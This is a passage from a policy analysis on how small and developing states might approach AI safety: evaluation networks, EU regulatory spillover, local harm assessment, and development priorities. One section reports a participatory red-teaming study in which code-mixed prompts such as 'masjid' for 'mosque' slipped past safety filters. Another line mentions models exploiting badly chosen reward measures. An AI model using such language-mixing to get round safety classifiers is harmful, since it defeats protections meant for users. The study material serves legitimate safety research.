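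Kenya's membership of the network gives it a say in how institutes test models, but not the means to test them itself. Schwab and colleagues scored 19 of their jurisdictions on economic weight, infrastructure, diplomacy and similar measures. Kenya came last overall and scored 0.56 out of 10 for resource wealth and computing infrastructure. In theory it could bring the network's methods to its neighbours and their problems to the network, but membership alone does not give it the staff to do so.

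The network mainly produces methods, not assessments of particular models. Its members agree that evaluators should explain their choices, make results repeatable and consider different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled which information evaluators should share or how flexible report templates should be, and a state that relies on others' tests needs answers to both. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get round a model's safeguards. This exception is sensible, but it covers some of the evidence a foreign regulator would most want to see.

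The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and use software, often another language model, to grade the answers. Under the guidance, evaluators first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. Then they survey public benchmarks, inspect some of the questions by hand, and check whether the difficulty is right and whether the model might have seen the answers in training. Next they fix the prompts and scoring rules, try to get the model's best performance if that is what they want to know, run the test and look for errors. People should grade a sample of the answers to check the automatic grader.

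The six officials could do parts of this themselves, because free software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many benchmarks installed. But the guidance leaves out much of what they need, including how to build new tests, adversarial attacks on safeguards, AI agents, how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Someone would still have to write the Tigrinya questions and decide whether 94 percent accuracy is good enough for a ward. The guidance also leaves open whether versions of tests that need less computing power count as good practice.

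The French institute's advice fits a small ministry better. *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators first settle which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if these reveal something. In the hospital's case, officials might ask whether the chatbot may translate prescriptions without a human check. If even one of 50 sample sentences produced an error like "insecticides", the answer would be no and they could stop testing.

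States outside the network could copy ZaZiBoNa and divide such work among themselves. Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House proposed something similar in a February 2026 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). She thinks global agreement on AI governance is out of reach, but that countries with few resources might pool computing power and align some of their rules. On the same panel, Halak Shirastava of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, recommended sharing red-team reports and coordinating public procurement. If several health ministries were considering the same chatbot, one could test it in Swahili and another in Amharic, and all could ask the supplier for the same documents before buying.

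### Whether EU rules protect other countries

A state might get some of the protection without doing any of this work. When a large market regulates a product, companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. If it holds for AI, a hospital in Addis Ababa would benefit from European safeguards even if Ethiopia had passed no AI law of its own. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the effect was particularly likely for large US technology companies with systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

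Christoph doubted this in an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise. He argues that European data protection law forced companies to rebuild how they store and process data, after which keeping a second, laxer system made no economic sense. With AI, the trained model is the expensive part, and it can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies. A company can give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and give others the minimum, at little extra cost. He makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself, provided the EU specifies them early enough.

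Iradukunda had argued the opposite in a 2025 post for the ILINA Program, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to models, not to the systems built on them, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code will in effect apply it worldwide.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because each is most persuasive about a different kind of rule. Training a model to refuse help with a biological weapon changes the model itself, so the change probably applies wherever the model is used. A risk assessment or a notice to users is easy to confine to Europe. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* finds that the AI Act is still very procedural, which supports Christoph's position on the Act as a whole. Iradukunda's claim concerns only the code's safety measures.

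Evidence of what companies do is mixed. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing from September 2026, reports that Anthropic applies its text watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the model's output, at model level worldwide, and explicitly links this to the AI Act. That supports Iradukunda's reasoning, although the briefing adds that the cost of running separate regional models may explain the decision better than European influence. Users outside the EU get the watermark either way. But this is one company's choice about a transparency measure, so it is weak evidence of how companies would treat safeguards that cost more or annoy customers.

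Companies can also keep a model out of a particular market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026) that 11 percent of them reached the EU late or never, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any in that period. Most models arrived in Europe on time, but the figures do not measure whether being released there made them any safer elsewhere.

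European influence is weakest where companies do not comply with the rules even in Europe. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* counted 20 missing summaries and found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The missing summaries matter in countries where suppliers build on Chinese open-weight models.

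The EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. A ministry that relies on European rules has to accept the EU's timetable and has no vote on relaxing them.

The ministry can still use what companies prepare for Europe. If Christoph is right, companies confine only the paperwork to one market, and that is what they could most cheaply supply elsewhere. Once a supplier has written a risk assessment for a hospital in Lyon, it can send a copy to Addis Ababa at almost no cost, and a purchasing contract can require it to do so.

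## The case for starting from local harms and local participation

Some researchers want a state to first find out, with its people's help, which AI harms threaten them, and then build its safety framework around those harms. A risk assessment for a hospital in Lyon is probably written for a place where the power stays on, a pharmacist checks each prescription and most patients speak French, so it could miss the worst dangers in Addis Ababa.

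Guterres told the Geneva Dialogue that safety would travel with the technology once countries aligned how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026) objects in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Their priorities differ. Dias reports that fraud by cybercriminals is among the most common AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island nations worry about AI's environmental effects and about control over indigenous languages and data. She advises governments to use a national risk assessment to choose what to test. Only 26.8 percent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, according to a finding quoted in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

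In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how a state might proceed. They write about Africa, but expect the same problem wherever people use AI in conditions its testers did not consider.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues treat risk as a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that allows the danger to do harm) and exposure (the extent to which the two meet). They illustrate this with WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. Vulnerability and exposure to the same hazard varied by region, but the campaign relied on sustained spraying and changed its methods little to suit each one. It helped eliminate malaria in many places but failed in Africa, where public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money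 went to eradication.

The same reasoning applies when a criminal group uses an AI model to attack an electricity grid. A test of the model's hacking ability measures only the hazard. The number of patients who die depends on whether hospitals have generators and enough staff to manage without computers. According to Ireri and colleagues, only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and WHO considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage.

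Frontier AI is arriving in these conditions anyway. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to relieve the shortage of health workers. The same shortage leaves fewer people to catch the tools' mistakes.

### A threshold that depends on the size of the economy

To decide which risks deserve testing first, Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk from frontier AI that results in critical harm. Harm is critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, normally over months, or hundreds within a few weeks, or if it causes losses equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. They based these numbers on recent African catastrophes, such as the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

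Developers' economic thresholds for catastrophe are much higher. Ireri and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so these figures may not reflect how the companies define catastrophe now.

Suppose the ministry's country has a GDP of $15 billion, 5 percent of which is $750 million. A loss of $200 billion, roughly the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, would be about 13 times its GDP. An AI-assisted attack could destroy the country's banking system with losses far below that figure. Even the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law would exclude a loss of $900 million, or 6 percent of the country's GDP.

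| Economy | GDP | 5 percent of GDP | A $200 billion loss compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | About 240 times |
| The ministry's country | $15 billion | $750 million | 13 times |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 times |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6 percent |

The 5 percent rule produces a figure close to the developers' threshold only for the United Kingdom. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact percentage is debatable. They chose one high enough to exclude ordinary losses but low enough that a country could probably recover. They did not scale the number of deaths in the same way. Since 2,000 deaths would be nearly one percent of São Tomé's population, a very small state would probably want to lower that number too.

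One proposal is for developers to adopt the 5 percent rule or something like it. A common international baseline could include such a rule, since every state would apply the same formula. But developers would have to consider damage country by country, and small markets give them little commercial reason to do so.

To count as severe, a risk must also involve harm that would not have happened without frontier AI and that comes suddenly. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would not qualify, because Ireri and colleagues think such slow harms need different methods. Their framework concentrates on existing dangers that AI could magnify, and they leave entirely new ones to other researchers.

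These conditions exclude most of the dangers to the hospital's patients, such as mistranslated prescriptions and fraud, which harm people one at a time. At the February 2026 roundtable that Digital Watch summarised, Kenya's technology envoy argued that the existential threats to Africa are immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency. A ministry could use the definition of severe risk to identify possible catastrophes, but it would need a separate and probably longer list of everyday harms.

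### Methods for a ministry with few resources

Ireri and colleagues match ways of identifying threats to five constraints that are common in African countries.

| Constraint | Method | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Find out how similar past events turned out, such as epidemics or power failures, and adjust for what AI changes. Then imagine several futures and check whether planned responses would work in each |
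| Poor connectivity | Scenario planning | Trace how AI affects people who are offline, for example through false rumours on the radio |
| Little technical expertise | Structured expert elicitation | Ask AI specialists what models will be able to do, and local specialists in health or infrastructure what would happen as a result |
| Weak state capacity | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who is supposed to control an AI system and what happens when each control fails |
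| Serious conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods to study how AI could worsen existing grievances, and test whether models produce incitement aimed at local ethnic divisions |

The least demanding of these need only desk research and public databases. The six officials could start with those, and study a risk in more depth only if it might cross the threshold for severe harm. They could also join an existing regional group, such as one run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and have its members check their work.

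Expert elicitation takes more organising. Experts give estimates and state how uncertain they are, and the organisers give more weight to estimates from those who did well on test questions with known answers. Splitting the questions among specialists means nobody has to understand both frontier AI and rural clinics. A foreign specialist might estimate how much a model could help someone spread a disease, while a local epidemiologist estimates how far the disease would travel before anyone noticed.

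In the hospital, a process analysis might begin with the nurse who is supposed to check the chatbot's translations. She cannot check them if she is alone on a night shift or doesn't read Tigrinya. Ireri and colleagues recommend designs that remain safe when human supervision fails, so the supplier might have to stop the chatbot from translating doses at all. They also want analysts to allow for the chance that the government will not act on an identified risk.

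Some of these pairings are more convincing than others. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that process analysis takes a lot of work and depends on how well the analyst knows the system. A weak state may lack both the time and a suitable analyst. Reference class forecasting takes little effort but works poorly when a technology has few precedents. The researchers also give no example of a ministry using the methods in this way, so it is unclear whether six officials could manage them.

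### Workshops with local people

Ireri and colleagues suggest that communities help write the scenarios in workshops, which they outline but don't report holding. Nurses, patients and local officials might discuss what they would do if the chatbot went offline during a cholera outbreak, after the hospital had let its interpreters go. They would finish with a few scenarios and a list of responses that would not work. People without internet access could take part, because the workshop needs only a room and someone to lead it.

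Actual workshops can be narrower. *Strengthening Samoa's readiness for AI risks* (2025) describes a two-day meeting that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held with Samoa's communications ministry that November. Experts, government agencies and regional partners discussed AI risks to online commerce, payment systems and public digital services, and aimed to draft action plans and agree on priorities. UNDP mentions no community groups among the participants.

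Many people may also struggle to describe harms from a technology they barely know. A speaker at the roundtable summarised by Digital Watch presented survey results in which 75 percent of South Africans knew very little about AI. UNDP's *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* reports that small shop owners in Ecuador considered AI somewhat irrelevant to their daily lives, and it recommends discussing concrete examples that people recognise. A patient with no opinion on AI governance, for instance, may well remember being given instructions that made no sense.

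### How participatory red-teaming works

Another way to involve people is to ask them to make a model fail. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, did this with text-to-image models. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, and chose cities outside the capitals and biggest metropolitan areas.

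Each university could recruit up to 200 adult students and 15 lecturers to supervise them, with a target of 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. Payments averaged $120 to $150 a person, so a full team would cost roughly $26,000 to $32,000, not counting the researchers' time. The students attended online workshops about AI harms, then met in person to try out prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. The organisers encouraged them to write prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful images.

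For each prompt, a student saw 12 images from several unnamed models. If one was harmful, the student submitted it, recorded the type of harm, the group it targeted and the technique used, and rewrote the prompt to describe the image. Supervisors checked the submissions and gave daily feedback, and the researchers met the supervisors every week. The work could be distressing. In Punjab, where the budget included a counsellor, about 39 percent of the students used the service.

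The students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. Only 83 of their prompts had also appeared in an earlier online challenge, in which an estimated 57 percent of participants were North American. Some of the failures would be hard for people outside the region to anticipate. A model asked for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people performing heart surgery produced a white man operating on a sheep. In Nigeria, participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft there.

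The students also mixed languages, as many people do in daily life. Rastogi and colleagues translated the mixed prompts entirely into English and ran both versions through two safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. Of the prompts that each filter judged unsafe in English, ShieldGemma passed 39 percent in their original form and Perspective API passed about 25 percent. For example, a prompt about serving raw pork in a "masjid" passed, but the same prompt with "mosque" did not. However, Perspective API flagged almost as many prompts only in mixed language as only in English. The results are therefore better evidence that the filters handle mixed language inconsistently than that mixing languages reliably gets prompts past them.

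Local recruitment did not increase every kind of cultural content. About 74 percent of prompts in the online challenge contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58 percent of the prompts the students wrote. The challenge prompts were mostly about art, while the students wrote more about food, rituals, social relations and law.

The students were looking for failures, so the study shows what can go wrong with image models but doesn't measure how often it does. University students also can't represent hospital patients. Not every complaint should become a rule. One participant, for example, flagged an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. A government would have to decide whether such offence is a safety problem, and participants might disagree with its decision.

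Similar projects have tested language models. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu et al., 2025) reports on a challenge in which 54 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries, all from academic and research institutions, identified both universal risks and risks specific to the region. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a collection of attacks on models in African languages. Several language models graded each attack, including for cultural specificity, and the organisers kept only attacks that worked consistently. This is quicker than having lecturers check each submission, but a model that fails to detect an insult in Hausa from a user may also miss it when grading.

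### What UNDP found in eleven countries and territories

UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme* explains that the programme began in early 2025 by collecting submissions from practitioners in 60 countries who deal with local harms in their work. Misinformation was the most common theme, at 26 percent, followed by gaps in governance at 23 percent and the effects of poor support for less widely used languages at 14 percent. The practitioners favoured local control over how to apply safeguards, but also wanted shared foundations such as global datasets. Many supporters of a local approach therefore want some of the common tools that supporters of a single baseline propose.

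The programme then held workshops, stakeholder sessions and other meetings with eleven countries and territories. The resulting study, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), finds that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen outside policy frameworks. Procurement offices make them when they choose a supplier, and civil servants make them when they start using a tool without guidance or approval. A routine software update can also introduce AI. If the six officials spent a year drafting a national framework, they might miss the hospital's contract.

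In Trinidad and Tobago, one of the eleven, stakeholders saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for legislation, according to UNDP. The government can write its expectations of suppliers into contracts, give public servants practical guidance, and ask harder questions before it buys. But responsibility for AI is spread across several institutions, which makes coordination difficult. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* describes a related problem in Rwanda, where the programme's work showed that the country needed clearer arrangements for coordinating on AI risks and escalating them.

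Workshops are a good way to learn how officials buy and use AI, but they can't show whether tougher contracts reduce harm. The eleven governments had also joined a programme on AI safety, so they may take the subject more seriously than most. The findings are still useful to the ministry because they identify people it can approach now, starting with whoever buys software for the hospitals.

### Risks that are the same everywhere

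Supporters of a local approach don't claim that every risk is local. Ireri and colleagues concluded that no distinctly African mechanism causes misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. They considered three possible sources. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a model can learn to exploit a badly chosen measure of success as readily in Lagos as in London. African developers also use the same model architectures as everyone else. African data differ from Western data, but Ireri and colleagues regard both as samples of the same range of human behaviour.

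Local conditions, such as languages with little training data, can still expose flaws that testers elsewhere have missed. Iradukunda gives the same reason for collecting African incident reports. This is compatible with the division of labour that supporters of reliance recommend, in which well-equipped institutes study why models become misaligned and the ministry tests the chatbot in its own hospitals.

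### Whether local studies arrive too late

Local studies can take so long that the decision they were meant to inform has already been made. Data on health or infrastructure may not exist, and by the time researchers have collected and checked them, a hospital may have switched to another model. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that a highly localised evaluation may be more accurate but arrive too late, whereas a faster one may have to use substitutes that only partly reflect local conditions.

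They reply that evaluators should balance realism, cost and speed, and concentrate on early signs of failures that could cause critical harm in a plausible worst case. Where local data are scarce, evaluators could save time by using a frontier model to generate some of the test scenarios, but they would lose some of the local knowledge that was the reason for the study. A model with little information about Ethiopian hospitals is likely to generate unrealistic scenarios.

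The case for local participation is stronger if the results can be reused. Rastogi and colleagues published their prompts and annotations, so others can try them on newer models without recruiting hundreds of students. A scenario about a power cut during an epidemic would remain relevant even after the hospital changed its chatbot. States may soon have more shared material to start from. Digital Futures Lab plans to publish a report before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland that categorises AI harms in the Global South.

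Reusable tests don't help if nobody can act on the results. UNDP warns that accountability is much harder to add once a government has built an AI system into its decisions. The ministry would therefore do well to time its studies to inform purchasing decisions. A small set of tests by Tigrinya-speaking nurses, completed before the hospital renews its contract, could do more for patients than a thorough national study that appears a year later.

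## The case for putting development first

Even a small set of tests written by nurses would take up some of the six officials' time. Many governments think such time is better spent on health, food, power, internet access and useful AI than on the risks of frontier models. Dias, who wants developing countries to do more testing, accepts that fighting hunger or ending ethnic violence naturally comes first in the poorest of them.

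### What else the officials could do

The opportunity cost of a task is the value of the best other use of the same time and money. If a ministry has six technical officials and two of them spend a year on an AI safety framework, it loses a third of its technical staff's work for that year. The two officials might otherwise have worked on a development project. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes one in Mali, where making a mobile app for community health workers more reliable more than doubled the chance that a worker completed the minimum number of home visits.

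Unmet basic needs are still enormous. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity, 68 percent lack consistent internet access, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Few people in the poorest countries use chatbots. By April 2025, about 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 percent in high-income countries. A finance minister could reasonably conclude that chatbots have done little direct harm there so far, while power cuts affect millions of people every day.

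Delay can also hurt people, especially where health workers are scarce. If the ministry holds back the hospital's chatbot for a year of testing, some patients who speak only Tigrinya may have no interpreter, and their doctors may have to guess at their symptoms. Officials should therefore compare the chatbot's mistakes with what happens without it.

This argument holds only if the AI works, and the evidence for that is thin. The World Bank counts 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 of them tested tools for front-line care with real patients and staff in low-resource settings, and 17 produced causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, because it had learned medical practices that suited those countries better. A hospital that followed its advice would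 have less money for medicines. A government that puts development first therefore has its own reasons to test AI before buying it.

### Small influence and nervous investors

The case for waiting is stronger for frontier models, because a small state can do little about them. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds the GDP of many developing countries. Public budgets for safety are tiny by comparison, even in large developing economies. Dias puts initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while the British and American institutes received $65 million and $82 million in 2025.

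Small states have more influence over how people use AI within their borders. Senegal's data protection commission stopped the use of facial recognition to monitor employees, which presumably required the cooperation of employers in Senegal and not of a foreign developer. The Philippines went further and blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexually explicit images until stronger safeguards were in place. Other governments were also pressing xAI at the time, so it is hard to know how much the Philippine block contributed to those safeguards.

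Governments also worry that rules will drive investors away. Developing countries attract about 40 percent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, and some compete hard for them. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity. A government offering such incentives will hesitate to impose new reporting duties. India once told technology companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

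India's retreat shows that companies can get a rule withdrawn, but not that the rule would have reduced investment. A World Bank survey of about 3,800 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle to using AI. Firms that did not use AI most often chose lack of knowledge or cost as their main reason, though laws and regulations were also an option. However, the survey covered firms that might use AI, not foreign companies deciding where to build, and most developing countries have few AI-specific rules for firms to cite.

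The Tony Blair Institute argues that regulation can attract investment by making a market predictable. It cites studies in which countries with stronger contract enforcement and more efficient trade rules received more foreign investment. A company may well value reliable courts and still dislike having to report incidents, so these studies provide little evidence about AI safety rules. The effect of such rules on investment in poor countries is largely unknown.

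### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank offers the most detailed plan for a government that wants to put development first. It distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local conditions, and advancing the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure they need. Nearly every country should adopt and adapt existing tools, but only a few can afford to advance the technology.

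Adoption depends on electricity, internet access and basic education, so the World Bank advises governments to keep investing in these first. It also advises them to help businesses find out which tools work, and to support services that people can call from a basic phone. To adapt AI, countries need local-language data, affordable computing power and technical skills. Developers can then build on open models at a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The World Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers responded to AI weather forecasts by spending up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog.

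On regulation, the World Bank advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards for testing, audits and risk management, because technical experts can update standards faster than parliaments can change laws. It also advises them to use existing privacy, consumer protection and cybersecurity laws against harms that are already happening. It recommends new rules only where gaps remain, and says these should be flexible and compatible with other countries' rules.

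This would save the six officials from drafting an AI law, but they would still have to choose the few standards that matter to a hospital from the more than 800 that exist or are in development. The World Bank acknowledges that companies may neglect wider social risks when safety conflicts with profit, and that developing countries have little say in how industry writes the standards. Existing laws also help only if someone enforces them, and many developing countries lack the money to enforce the modern privacy and consumer laws they have.

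The World Bank also wants governments to buy AI against clear performance standards and keep checking it afterwards, rather than leave testing until later. One example is WHO's benchmark for AI that screens for tuberculosis, which puts finding real cases ahead of avoiding false alarms. A similar standard for the chatbot might require it to flag every uncertain dosage, even if nurses then had to check many correct translations.

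### Fear of retaliation

A government that wants stricter rules may still worry about how the United States would react. The EU's AI Act requires some foreign companies to document their models and assess whether they meet European requirements, and the EU has faced threats of tariffs and other trade measures in response. Given this, Dias thinks it is "not hard to imagine" similar pressure on developing countries that pass similar laws. Most have less economic and political weight than the EU, and those that depend on foreign aid have more to lose.

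This is an inference from the reaction to EU rules, and Dias gives no example of a developing country that lost trade or aid because of an AI safety rule. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because a government that fears retaliation may never pass the rule that would provoke it. Even a slight risk of losing a health grant could outweigh the benefits of a law the ministry would struggle to enforce.

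The risk probably depends on whom a rule affects. Requiring every foreign developer to submit its models for inspection would resemble the European provisions that caused the dispute. Telling public hospitals to have a person check translated prescriptions would cost an American company very little. Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission even used existing law to fine Meta $220 million in July 2024 for violating data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Nigeria is a large market, though, and a smaller country might be more cautious.

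### Four kinds of priorities

Developing countries do not all want the same things from AI governance. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, classifies them by capability and by their governments' priorities. It measures capability by infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. It identifies priorities from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of international cooperation.

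| Type | Main priority | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Using AI for development goals | Most African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Technological and regulatory independence | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Working through regional and global institutions | Pacific island states, Caribbean countries |

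These types describe broad tendencies and may not fit individual countries. Kenya, for example, belongs to the African Union but is drafting demanding AI legislation. Cai and Guan also argue that a government's capability restricts which policies it can choose. If so, some governments may put development first because they lack the capacity to do anything else, and their current priorities would be a poor guide to what they would do with more staff.

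Cai and Guan combine development with safety in their own recommendations. They consider seats at international meetings less important than the ability to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and use computing power. They also want contracts with foreign partners to protect countries from being locked in to one supplier.

### What China's new organisation offers

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) appeals to governments with these priorities. By November 2026 it had grown from 29 to 38 founding members. Writing for the state news agency, Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that its foreign ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

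Under its founding agreement, the World AI Cooperation Organization will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds that members are to share experience and technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. These aims do not specify how much help a ministry will receive or when.

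*Интеллектуальное большинство*, Sytnik's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the most detailed description of the agreement. Each member has one vote on the governing council, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Members pay annual dues, and the organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share. It intends to help align technical standards but has no permanent body for independent scientific review. A small state would thus have an equal vote but no independent experts to help it judge proposed standards.

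The concrete offers so far come from the Chinese government and are for developing countries in general. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Split equally among 100 countries, that would be 50 each, more than enough for all six officials. China has also promised a weather-warning system to 30 countries, Sytnik notes. Both could help a poor state, but neither would show the ministry whether the chatbot translates Tigrinya safely.

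Joining WAICO may harm a country's relations with the United States. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that states could lose their place in the American system if they also join the Chinese one. The draft is closer to the retaliation that Dias fears than anything in the European dispute, because it applies to countries with much less power than the EU. But the penalty would be for joining a rival organisation, and a country could adopt safety rules without doing that.

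### Whether safety makes adoption possible

The main reply is that a country needs safety to benefit from AI at all. In the Brookings article *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety work prevents expensive failures and gives people and investors enough confidence to use new technology.

The best evidence on cost against putting development first is a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. Such a loss would set back any development plan, and AI could make these attacks more frequent. But the attackers did not need frontier AI, and the usual defences are backups, software updates and trained staff. The attack is a good reason to include cybersecurity in a development budget, but it doesn't show that a small ministry should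 test frontier models.

The argument about trust is less convincing. Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, a lack of trust cannot be holding adoption back. Dias, however, reports overreliance in some countries and scepticism in others. Where people trust AI too much, good safety work might reduce their use of it, at least for tasks it does badly.

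Wiaterek and colleagues also credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, to strong security and institutional backing. The history supports the narrower conclusion that Kenya dealt with the most obvious danger, the loss of customers' savings, before launch and left the comprehensive law until later. When Safaricom launched M-PESA in 2007, Kenya had no law written for such services. The central bank allowed the launch on conditions, including that customers' money stay in a trust account at a commercial bank. Parliament passed a law on payment systems only in 2011.

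### The comparison with nuclear power

Wiaterek and colleagues also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They use it to illustrate how ignoring local risks, such as limited engineering capacity or environmental dangers, can lead to massive failures.

Bataan supports this only in part. Ferdinand Marcos's government ordered the plant in the 1970s, and it was almost finished when he fell from power in February 1986. The Chernobyl accident followed in April, and Corazon Aquino's government decided not to open the plant. Critics had warned about a nearby volcano and earthquake faults, which fits the lesson, but they also alleged corruption in awarding the contract. The change of government and the alarm after Chernobyl also contributed to the decision. Wiaterek and colleagues do not separate these causes, so the case cannot show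 that better safety planning would have produced a working plant.

A supporter of putting development first could also cite the Bataan nuclear plant as a poor country's costly attempt to buy advanced technology before it was ready. Both sides could agree that a country should investigate a site before building on it. The same lesson applies less strongly to AI, because a hospital can cancel a chatbot subscription, while a reactor built near a volcano can't be moved. Cancelling becomes harder, though, once the hospital has let its interpreters go.

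Wiaterek and colleagues contrast Bataan with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of including safety in its training and infrastructure programmes. A country planning its first reactor usually has a decade or more to train a regulator, and no reactor can lawfully start without a licence. A hospital can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, so the ministry will seldom have time to build an institution first. It could still follow the agency in making safety part of the project. If a donor pays for the chatbot, for instance, the grant could also cover the nurses' time to test it.

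### Which safety work can wait

Opportunity cost is a reason to postpone some AI safety tasks, but not AI safety as a whole. People who want to put development first often fail to distinguish the two. The six officials have good reason to let better-equipped institutes test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. A general AI law might also wait if existing laws cover the worst harms.

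Checking the hospital's chatbot is different because patients are already using it, no foreign institute is likely to test it on that hospital's prescriptions, and the ministry can restrict its use without the developer's consent. A trial with 50 sentences would take little time from other work, and investors and Washington would have little reason to object. The order of the remaining tasks depends on what each state can do. A national incident database could probably wait, but nurses already need someone to call when they catch another mistranslation.

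## Whether adopting a framework produces working institutions

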